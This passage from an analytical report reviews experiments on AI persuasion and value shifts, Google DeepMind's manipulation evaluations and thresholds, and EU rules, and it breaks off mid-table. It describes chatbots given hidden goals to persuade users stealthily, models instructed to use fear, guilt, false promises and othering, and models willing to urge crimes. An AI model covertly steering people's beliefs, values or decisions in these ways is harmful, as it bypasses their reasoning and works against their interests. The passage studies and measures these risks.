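### Whether to count shifts caused by beliefs

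One argument for counting belief-driven shifts is that they change decisions just as much. Ana takes job C whether the chatbot has lowered the weight she puts on social benefit or her opinion of the programme. Grant and Karni (2002) acknowledge in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?* that only the product of probability and utility matters for predicting one person's choices. An evaluation that ignored beliefs would also miss a chatbot that steered its users entirely by lying to them.

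But new beliefs don't affect all behaviour equally. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When the AI argued for the theory, three of the four models made people believe it much more, but the share who would publish a supporting post rose by less than 9 points with every model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. The posts were hypothetical, but the result is a reason to measure decisions as well as beliefs.

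The main argument against counting these shifts is that they may be ordinary learning, which is often why people consult a chatbot. If B's programme has no chance of working, B is worth only 50 units to Ana by her original weights, while C is worth 71. Learning the truth and taking C makes her better off by the equivalent of $2,100 a month. If the programme has an 80% chance, being talked out of it leaves her worse off by the equivalent of $300 a month. Once the facts are known, her unchanged weights are enough to judge whether the new choice is better for her, whereas a preference shift can look good by her new weights and bad by her old ones. An alarm that responded only to changed choices would go off for an honest warning as well as for a lie.

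Telling changed preferences from changed beliefs also matters for deciding what to do. Grant and Karni describe a concert producer who hires an advertising agent and infers the agent's beliefs from bets. The agent thinks low, moderate and high demand are equally likely but, out of envy, enjoys money more when the producer earns less. The producer therefore wrongly concludes from the bets that the agent sees a 50% chance of low demand. She offers a bonus that ought to make someone with that belief run a broad campaign, but the agent runs a narrow one. A company that misread Ana's shift could make a similar mistake. Showing her good evidence for the programme would restore B's appeal if she had come to doubt the programme, but would achieve little if she no longer cared about it.

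It therefore makes sense to report belief-driven and preference-driven shifts separately, and to check whether the new beliefs are accurate. True statements can still mislead, and whether that counts as manipulation depends on the definition an evaluation uses. Some of a chatbot's claims to Ana may also be moral rather than factual. If it argued that she owes more to her family than to strangers, and she agreed, she might describe this as learning something about morality or as caring less about strangers. Researchers can't stipulate the answer to a moral question as they can a programme's chance of success.

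## What experiments with AI chatbots have measured

In the imagined trials of job-seekers, the chatbot's effect was between 0.4 and 1.2 standard deviations after eight weeks. Four experiments from 2026 give some idea of whether effects of that size are realistic. Two measured value priorities or moral judgments, and two measured political attitudes. The reported effects range from 0.03 standard deviations to more than 2, but much of that variation comes from differences in how the researchers designed the experiments and calculated d.

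### Value priorities after a short conversation

In the trial by Rahman and colleagues, 200 American adults advised strangers on three dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city, and rated Schwartz's value portraits after each one. Before writing their advice on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 participants, the control group, read a fixed AI-written text about the dilemma. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

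The main measure, the personal-focus score, uses four groups of Schwartz's values. Openness to change and self-enhancement (such as success and power) count as personal, while conservation (such as security and tradition) and self-transcendence (such as caring for others) count as social:

personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) ÷ 10

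The weights are the number of portraits in each group. If Ana averaged 4.5 on openness, 3 on self-enhancement, 4 on conservation and 5 on self-transcendence, her score would be 3.86 − 4.5 = −0.64, so she would lean towards the social side. Raising her self-enhancement average by one point would raise her score by 0.43.

The largest effect in the trial was with ChatGPT, which raised the score by 0.43 points compared with the control group. Claude raised it by 0.38 and Gemini by 0.31. The standard deviation before the conversations was 0.84, so the effect sizes (d) were 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37. With only 50 people per group, each estimate is uncertain by roughly a quarter of a point either way. Most of the rise came from self-enhancement. Uncentred ratings for self-transcendence fell by at most 0.2 points, so there is little sign that people cared less about others.

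#### The change as a rotation

Rahman and colleagues also describe the shift as a rotation on Schwartz's circle. They place openness at 0°, self-transcendence at 90°, conservation at 180° and self-enhancement at 270°, which puts the purely personal direction at 315°. They then compare the changes in opposite groups:

horizontal movement = (change in openness − change in conservation) ÷ 2

vertical movement = (change in self-transcendence − change in self-enhancement) ÷ 2

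Suppose Ana's centred scores rise by 0.2 for openness and 0.3 for self-enhancement, and fall by 0.2 for conservation and 0.3 for self-transcendence. She moves 0.2 horizontally and −0.3 vertically, which is a distance of √(0.2² + 0.3²) = 0.36 in the direction 304°. In the trial, the three chatbot groups moved by 0.36 to 0.41 in directions between 290° and 300°. The control group moved by 0.15 at 17°.

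This angle gives only the direction of the change, and the distance gives its size. The 62 degrees calculated earlier for Ana's utilities instead measured how far apart her old and new preferences were. The word "rotation" can therefore mislead. If Ana cares most about others and her scores move towards self-enhancement, on the opposite side of the circle, her profile becomes flatter without turning.

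Rotation accounted for at least 99% of the movement in every chatbot group and 75% in the control group. Rahman and colleagues take the chatbot groups' figures to mean that the four groups of values moved together. If the four changes were pure noise, rotation would still account for two thirds of the movement on average, and for at least 99% about one time in ten. But it is unlikely that all three chatbot groups would reach 99% and move in nearly the same direction by chance.

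#### What the control group shows

The control group read AI-written considerations, so the trial estimates only the additional effect of talking to a chatbot. The conversations took about 3.7 minutes longer than the reading, so part of that effect may come from thinking about the dilemma for longer.

After the third dilemma, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08 points, partly because the control group's scores rose by 0.11 between the second and third dilemmas. The chatbot groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 over the same period. The conversations may have sped up a change that writing about such dilemmas causes anyway.

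The effect was gone by the end of the session, which typically took half an hour, so it was not value drift. It could still matter to someone who makes a decision straight after a conversation. If Ana accepted offer C that afternoon, she would have the job long after her priorities had returned to normal. However, the participants were advising strangers, and people may be harder or easier to influence when the decision is their own.

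### Moral judgments after two weeks

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more durable effect. In Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promoted a relative who was bad at her job. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating without revealing this aim. For the other four, it chatted about a harmless subject, such as whether cats or dogs are better. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

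The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If it was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random.

| | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Harmless chats, same 47 people | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
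| Harmless chats, same 26 people | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Teng and colleagues say that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks. After subtracting the change in the harmless chats, the effect for leniency did not grow: it was −0.47 points both after the chat and at the follow-up. The effect for strictness, measured the same way, grew from 1.25 to 1.52 points. But only 26 of the 47 people had rated any act below 5, and the rise in their ratings between the chat and the follow-up was not statistically significant.

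The reported values of d are very large, at 0.83 and 1.05 for leniency and 1.58 and 2.27 for strictness (the paper's abstract gives 2.07 for the last). Teng and colleagues don't say which standard deviation they used. Dividing the strictness changes by the standard deviation of the same acts' first ratings gives 1.40 and 1.65. These are still inflated, because selecting ratings below 5 reduces the standard deviation. Using the standard deviation of the first ratings in the harmless chats instead gives 0.96 and 1.14 for strictness, and 0.41 and 0.55 for leniency.

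#### Regression to the mean

The first rating determined the direction of persuasion, so regression to the mean and the chatbot pushed ratings in the same direction. The harmless chats don't correct for this because their first ratings averaged about 5.5, where little regression would be expected.

Regression could be large enough to matter. The follow-up participants' first ratings averaged about 6. If ratings two weeks apart correlate at 0.7, acts that started at 7.48 should fall without any persuasion:

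expected later rating = 6 + 0.7 × (7.48 − 6) = 7.04

That is a fall of 0.44 points, about two thirds of the 0.67-point fall that Teng and colleagues observed. By the same calculation, acts that started at 3.19 should rise by 0.84 points, more than half of the 1.48-point rise they observed.

Teng and colleagues respond by splitting the acts in the harmless chats into those rated above 5 at the start and those rated below it. Neither group's ratings changed significantly over the five minutes, whereas ratings did change when the chatbot tried to persuade, which is good evidence of an immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, ratings that had started above 5 in the harmless chats fell significantly, as expected from regression to the mean, while ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted.

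But the same pattern would appear if the persuasion had faded. The chatbot would have lowered one set of ratings at once, and regression would have lowered the other set later. People can remember a rating for five minutes but probably not for two weeks, which would explain why regression appeared only at the follow-up. A better test, which Teng and colleagues don't report, would compare the total change since the first rating between acts whose first ratings were equally high. Choosing the direction of persuasion at random would have avoided the problem, because regression would then have increased the chatbot's apparent effect in some conversations and reduced it in others.

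It is also unclear whether participants' moral standards changed. The researchers told the chatbot to raise mitigating factors, such as the pressure someone was under, so participants may only have changed their view of what had happened. Their views on how severely to punish the acts did not change consistently. Participants found the persuasive and harmless chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants didn't notice the influence, but asking them directly would have been better evidence.

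### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured persuasion in 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

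| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The human experts had strong incentives, including a top prize of £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and researched them in advance. In the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which was not statistically significant.

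The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This suggests that many participants changed their beliefs about what a policy would do, and not necessarily what they wanted from it.

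Another experiment measured real donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to a professional canvasser or, in the control group, to an AI about something else. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

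Giving up money is better evidence than a rating, though £1 is a small sacrifice. The donations don't show that people became more generous. The researchers had told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve, so participants may have cared about children as much as before but come to think their money would do more good.

### Eight weeks of persuasion in everyday use

The trial most like Ana's eight weeks comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

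- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. It could do so only once per conversation, in one or two sentences.
- Another 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income with a chatbot inside the final survey.

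Eight weeks of stealth persuasion by a chatbot moved attitudes by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. This is 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.07), barely distinguishable from zero. A single overt conversation moved attitudes by 0.49 points, or 0.36 standard deviations. The standard deviation is that of people whose chatbots had no secret instructions, measured just before the conversation in the final survey. In a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, stealth persuasion would have gained the chatbot's side 1 percentage point, and the overt conversation would have gained it 21.

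The chatbot rarely had a chance to persuade. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. Mentions were this rare even though the researchers added suggested topics and economic news after five weeks to create more openings.

Rarity explains only part of the weak result. The secret instructions increased the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If they affected nobody else, the effect on those people was:

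0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. People whose earlier chats offered many openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered few, but their attitudes moved no further. Brief remarks may simply not persuade much. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences naming basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt one.

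Some of the effect may also have worn off before the survey. Among people who had raised a suitable topic within the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect was 0.10 standard deviations, or 0.14 for those the persuasion reached. This group was not a random subset, so the comparison is only suggestive. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up over time.

The stealth group was slightly more likely than the ordinary group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade people more but lose more customers. However, the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which they expected people to be easy to persuade, and both choices should have made persuasion easier than usual.

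### The results side by side

The table shows changes relative to the control group. The researchers reported the values of d, except the one for the personal-focus score one task later, which is calculated from their figures.

| Experiment | Change | d (standard deviation used) | When measured | Control | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, personal focus | +0.31 to +0.43 points | 0.37 to 0.51 (all participants at the start) | Same task | Read AI text | Online session |
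| The same, one task later | −0.06 to +0.08 points | −0.07 to 0.10 (all participants at the start) | Minutes later | Read AI text | Online session |
| Teng and colleagues, leniency | −0.47 points on a 1–9 scale, both times | 0.83, then 1.05 (not stated) | Straight after, then two weeks | Harmless chats, same people | Laboratory |
| Teng and colleagues, strictness | +1.25, then +1.52 points on a 1–9 scale | 1.58, then 2.27 (not stated) | Straight after, then two weeks | Harmless chats, same people | Laboratory |
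| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's effect on attitudes | +12.9, then +1.9 points on a 0–100 scale | Not given | Straight after, then about ten months | Non-political chat | Online session |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's effect on donations | +21.3 pence out of £1 | Not given | Straight after | Non-political chat | Online session |
| Velez and colleagues, stealth | +0.05 points on a 1–5 scale | 0.034 (people without secret instructions) | End of eight weeks | Ordinary chatbot | Everyday use |
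| Velez and colleagues, overt | +0.49 points on a 1–5 scale | 0.36 (people without secret instructions) | Straight after | Chat about autumn | Online survey |

The job-seekers' prices for a point of social benefit had a standard deviation of $150. On that scale, the stealth effect would be about $5, the effect of the overt conversation $54, and the shifts in personal focus $56 to $77. The imagined chatbot's effect of −$60 is therefore about as large as the effect a real chatbot can have in one conversation, measured immediately afterward. The −$180 effect in the second imagined trial is far larger than any effect in the table with a stated standard deviation.

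The experiments on overt political persuasion produced shifts of nearly the same relative size. A shift of 0.49 points on a 1-to-5 scale is 12% of the scale's range, and a shift of 12.9 points on a 0-to-100 scale is 13%. Because the countries, issues and AI models differed, the similarity suggests that an effect of about this size is typical when someone spends several minutes discussing a policy with an AI that is trying to persuade them.

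The stealth effect is smaller mainly because people rarely discussed the issue, and only briefly when they did. The shift in personal focus needs another explanation, since those chatbots weren't trying to persuade anyone and still produced a d similar to overt persuasion's. The dilemmas all set personal interests against obligations to others, so talking about them may have brought ambition to mind just before people answered questions about it in the portraits. That would also explain why the effect faded so quickly.

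### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up. 2,782 people rated the policies again five to ten months after the conversations, usually after about ten. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not registered a plan for these follow-ups in advance.

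About 14% of the AI's effect on attitudes remained after ten months. This change was in opinions on single policies and may reflect remembered facts, so it shouldn't be called value drift. But it is hard to explain as an attempt to please the researchers, since few people would remember for that long which answer the researchers had wanted.

Velez and colleagues measured in more detail how an effect fades. Before the trial on basic income, they randomly assigned people enrolled on their platform to a chatbot that defended social media's effect on mental health or one that gave a balanced account, and paid them to discuss the subject. The chatbot defending social media moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations at first and by 0.10 three weeks later. The effect was between 0.06 and 0.08 from the fifth week to the eighth, and 0.03 after nine weeks, when it was no longer statistically significant.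 The most persistent change was in whether people thought scientists agreed that social media is harmful, which is a belief, not a preference.

The researchers had also planned to survey people again four weeks after the basic income trial, but they cancelled the follow-up because the stealth effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much of the far larger overt effect would have lasted.

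Changes in values can last longer when an exercise targets those values directly. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment without AI in which a 30-minute exercise led people to convince themselves that caring for others is important. The effects were still detectable four weeks later. A chatbot could run a similar exercise, and people who argue themselves into a position may hold on to it better than people who only hear arguments for it.

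Repeated conversations may also change how people use a chatbot before they change what people want. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. People whose model remembered earlier conversations or knew their answers to a survey sought advice and shared information differently from users of an ordinary model. If Ana started telling her chatbot more about herself and consulting it more often, it would have more opportunities to influence her later. Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship and emotional support, could influence people even more because of the relationship, but none of the four main experiments tested one.

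### The gap between laboratory and field

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they measure how persuasive a chatbot is once someone has agreed to discuss politics with it. Simon (2026) similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that long conversations like theirs are hard to reproduce outside a paid study.

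Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI models were as persuasive as the experiments suggest, the effects should already be visible, because political campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the models. Tadepalli finds no evidence of such effects. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks that AI is probably not more persuasive than professionals outside the laboratory, but stresses how little anyone knows about its persuasive abilities.

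The lack of visible effects is weak evidence that there are none. A shift of a few hundredths of a standard deviation could decide a close election, yet it would be impossible to notice without a large control group. Low costs could also make up for small effects. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaigning, including the cost of reaching people.

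Laboratory experiments could understate some kinds of influence. Participants usually meet an unfamiliar chatbot once, whereas regular users may trust one that has months of information about them. It is uncertain whether that information helps it persuade. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reports Google DeepMind's own trials, notes conflicting findings on whether personalized messages are more persuasive. The stealth chatbot was also instructed to be subtle, and Velez and colleagues had not trained it to persuade. A company that trained its chatbot to persuade and let it be less subtle might get a larger effect.

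The field result also depends heavily on the topic. In one week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. A chatbot meant to influence votes has to wait for users to raise the subject or risk making them suspicious. Ana brings up her job offers herself, so the chatbot has a reason to mention salary or social benefit in each conversation. It could influence her as often as an overt persuader while being as hard to notice as a stealthy one. Neither the laboratory experiments nor the field trial tested that combination over several weeks.

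## Thresholds that AI developers and regulators use

Some AI developers run their own persuasion trials before they release a model. Google DeepMind uses the results to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the procedure, which also covers risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The company added harmful manipulation to the framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

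Google DeepMind's framework centres on critical capability levels, the levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. A model would reach the level for manipulation if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The definition has no numerical thresholds for "substantially" or "severe". Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and it expects that the definition may change.

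Google DeepMind also sets a lower alert threshold, which should warn it before a model reaches the critical level. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the gap between the two as a safety buffer. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next round of testing will reach the critical level. If a model crosses the threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level and plan a response, usually more safeguards. A model at the critical level can go on general release only after the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

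Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stayed below the alert threshold for manipulation but crossed the one for cyberattacks. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro crossed the cyberattack alert threshold by solving 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges. It solved none of 13 harder challenges that simulate complete attacks, so the company concluded that the model was below the critical level and kept its safeguards in place.

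The framework also lets the company update an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, provided the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible if the original threshold was too low, but it makes the threshold a weaker commitment than one that stays fixed whatever the result.

### What the Gemini 3 tests found

Before releasing Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind ran a study in Britain that compared 421 people who talked to an AI with 189 who read flashcards of common arguments for or against a position. The company instructed the AI to win people over to a particular position and gave it a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Participants rated their opinion before and after, and could then sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

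Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the flashcards on most measures. It was not significantly more effective than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results did not come near the alert threshold.

The comparison with the older model is weak evidence that nothing had changed. Even if 421 people talked to each model, only about 190 in each group would probably have started out opposed to the model's position. If the older model won over 40% of those opponents and the newer one 50%, the difference would have a standard error of about 5 points, so a study of this size would miss it about half the time. Smaller improvements could also add up unnoticed. If each of five successive models won over 4 points more opponents than the last, every comparison would probably detect no difference, although the total gain would be 20 points. Comparing every model with the flashcards would detect such a trend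 better, because the flashcards stay the same from one test to the next.

Three months later, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and again reported that the model was below the alert threshold. The largest odds ratio for a change in belief was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. The company does not give the threshold's value in the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card or in the manipulation section of the Gemini 3 Pro report. If the threshold were a single odds ratio, it would have to be above 3.6. But under the framework, alert thresholds can draw on expert assessments as well as test results, so there may be no single number.

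Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 15 pages to harmful manipulation, up from about three in the Gemini 3 Pro report. The figures discussed here are for the Gemini 3 generation.

### Converting an odds ratio into people

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 50% of people change their minds, the odds are 1, and if 20% do, they are 0.25. An odds ratio divides the odds in the AI group by the odds in the control group. To turn it back into a share of people, the reader needs to know the control group's share, p:

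share in the AI group = (odds ratio × p) ÷ (1 − p + odds ratio × p)

| People who change their minds without the AI | With the AI, at an odds ratio of 3.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 11 points |
| 50% | 78% | 28 points |

The same odds ratio can therefore correspond to very different numbers of people changing their minds. The odds ratio appears in the model card as "3.6x", which is easy to misread as "3.6 times as many people". That reading is impossible when half the control group changes its mind, because 3.6 times 50% is 180%.

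### The study of 10,101 people

The fullest account of the method is *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, in which Canfer Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each person considered a question about public policy, investment or health. One group discussed it with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques (explicit steering). In a second group, the model had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone or make things up (non-explicit steering). The control group turned over cards that also favoured one side.

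The researchers then measured four outcomes. Two of them concerned opinions, which participants gave on a scale from 0 to 100:

- A belief counted as strengthened if people who already leaned towards the model's side, or were neutral, moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale.
- A belief counted as flipped if people who had leaned the other way crossed the midpoint.

The other two were a stated commitment, such as signing a petition or asking to see a financial adviser, and a commitment of money. In the policy studies, participants could give part of a bonus of about £3 to a campaign group. In the investment studies, they could stake a bonus on their chosen strategy. In the health studies, they could trade a bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, but participants didn't know that until the end.

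The table gives odds ratios relative to the cards. In each cell, the first figure is for explicit steering and the second for non-explicit steering.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Flipped belief | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Stated commitment | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
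| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Opinions moved more than actions did. With explicit steering, the model changed the minds of about 49% of the people who opposed its position on public policy, compared with 31% for the cards. But 14.7% of people donated after talking to the model, compared with 12.1% after reading the cards, and that difference could be due to chance. The clearest effect on money was in finance, where 62% of people staked their bonus after talking to the model, compared with 52% after reading the cards. In health, the model without manipulative instructions strengthened fewer people's beliefs than the cards did.

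For a rough comparison with the chatbot trials described earlier, an odds ratio can be converted into a standardised effect:

d ≈ natural logarithm of the odds ratio × √3 ÷ π

Converting an odds ratio to d assumes that final opinions follow a bell-shaped (logistic) curve with the same spread in both groups. Under that assumption, the odds ratio of 2.10 for flipped beliefs on public policy gives a d of about 0.41, measured in standard deviations of final opinions among people who started out opposed. Velez and colleagues found a d of 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation. The similarity may be a coincidence, because their control group had a neutral chat, while Google DeepMind's read one-sided arguments.

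#### How the cards affect the result

The cards account for much of the gap that makes the finance results look alarming next to the health results. The next table shows the share of people whose beliefs grew stronger under explicit steering.

| | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reading cards | 47% | 17% | 58% |
| After talking to the AI | 56% | 49% | 59% |
| Odds ratio | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04 |

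The AI strengthened beliefs least often in finance, which had the highest odds ratio, and most often in health, which had the lowest. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards were unusually convincing because they looked like reviews from other users, while the finance cards imitated analysts' opinions. A company could therefore lower its model's odds ratio by writing more convincing cards, without changing the model.

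The choice of subject can also affect whether a model crosses an alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro's highest odds ratio was 3.6 according to the later model card, but 4.76 in this study. If the threshold had been 4, it would have passed the first test and failed the second.

Results also varied by country. India differed significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health questions, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to commit to some action. The British study that the company used to assess Gemini 3 Pro is therefore a poor guide to the model's effect on Indian users.

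#### What counts as a flip

Suppose Ana rates her preference between offers B and C on a scale from 0 (strongly prefers C) to 100 (strongly prefers B). If a chatbot arguing for C moves her from 51 to 49, the study counts this as a flip. If it moves her from 100 to 55, the study doesn't, although the shift is more than twenty times as large. It also doesn't count her belief as strengthened, because she started out preferring B, so it would record no change in her belief.

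Counting only the people who switch sides could badly mislead a company. For example, one hypothetical chatbot might move each of 100 opponents from 49 to 51, while another moves each of 100 opponents from 5 to 45. The first would rate as far more dangerous because it flips all 100 and the second flips none, even though the second changes opinions by 20 times as much.

The measure of strengthened belief has a similar fault. It counts a move from 98 to 99, which covers half of the remaining distance to 100, but not a move from 60 to 79, which covers slightly less than half.

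Counting flips makes practical sense because a vote, or a choice between two jobs, depends on which side of the midpoint a person is on, and small shifts matter when many people are close to it. But a flip rate then measures changed decisions in one particular population. The average change on the scale would show how far the chatbot moved people, and it can be calculated from the original ratings.

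### Counting manipulative techniques

A company can also count how often a model tries to manipulate people, whether or not it succeeds. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to search the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, and othering (portraying a group of people as a hostile "them"). At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and 8.8% of replies without it.

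On policy questions, the explicitly steered model gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other model, but the outcomes differed little. It flipped 49% of its opponents, compared with 46% for the other model. About 40% and 39% of people, respectively, signed the petition, and the shares who donated were almost identical. Explicit steering produced significantly more flips in health and more strengthened beliefs in finance, but the researchers counted manipulative techniques only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether the techniques caused these differences.

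The association with success also varied by technique. People were less likely to accept the model's position if the conversation contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to if it contained othering or cast doubt on the reliability of other people and institutions. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear mostly when people were already resisting, which could make such appeals look ineffective even if they worked.

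The counts are uncertain. The language model that did the counting was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones, where human judges also disagreed. When a language model simulated the participant, manipulative techniques appeared in 64.5% of replies with explicit steering and 22.3% without, both more than twice the rates with real people.

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but there was no sign that it was more persuasive. Google DeepMind judges how close a model is to the critical level mainly by its measured effect on people, because that level concerns what a model could achieve if misused. An increase in manipulative replies would therefore not trigger an alert unless people's beliefs or behaviour also changed more.

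### European law and other developers

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI practices that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, or that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The ban applies only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. For manipulative techniques, the person must also have made a decision that they would not otherwise have made. Researchers can estimate what people would have decided without the technique by using a control group.

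Suppose the firm behind offer C paid for Ana's chatbot, which secretly lowered the weight she puts on social benefit. Taking C instead of B costs her $300 a month by her old weights but gains her $700 a month by her new ones. A court would have to decide whether $300 a month is significant and whether to judge the harm by her preferences from before the manipulation. If it used her new preferences, a manipulator that had changed them enough could argue that it had done her no harm.

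The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice addresses risks on a much larger scale. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The code lets developers define the risk levels at which they will act, so, like Google DeepMind's documents, it gives no numerical threshold. Akbulut and colleagues note that both the Act and the code define manipulation mainly by harmful outcomes. They argue for examining a model's conduct too, because a company can observe conduct before release and because trying to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs them even if the attempt fails.

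Other developers treat persuasion differently. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation as a dual-use capability, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. OpenAI used to rate its models' persuasiveness before release, but in April 2025 it removed persuasion from the categories tracked by its safety framework and left it to its usage policies and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models but made no commitments about them because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood.

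Outside groups also test what models will try to persuade people to believe or do. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test in which researchers ask a model to persuade someone. The requests range from arguing that cake is better than pie to recruiting for terrorism. Leading models refuse almost every direct request for help with a crime, but many readily tried to persuade other people to commit one. When researchers repeated the test, GPT and Claude models did better than before and Gemini models did worse. The test measures only whether a model tries to persuade, so it needs no human participants and can't show whether anyone would be convinced.

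### Lasting changes in values

| Rule or test | Concerns | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
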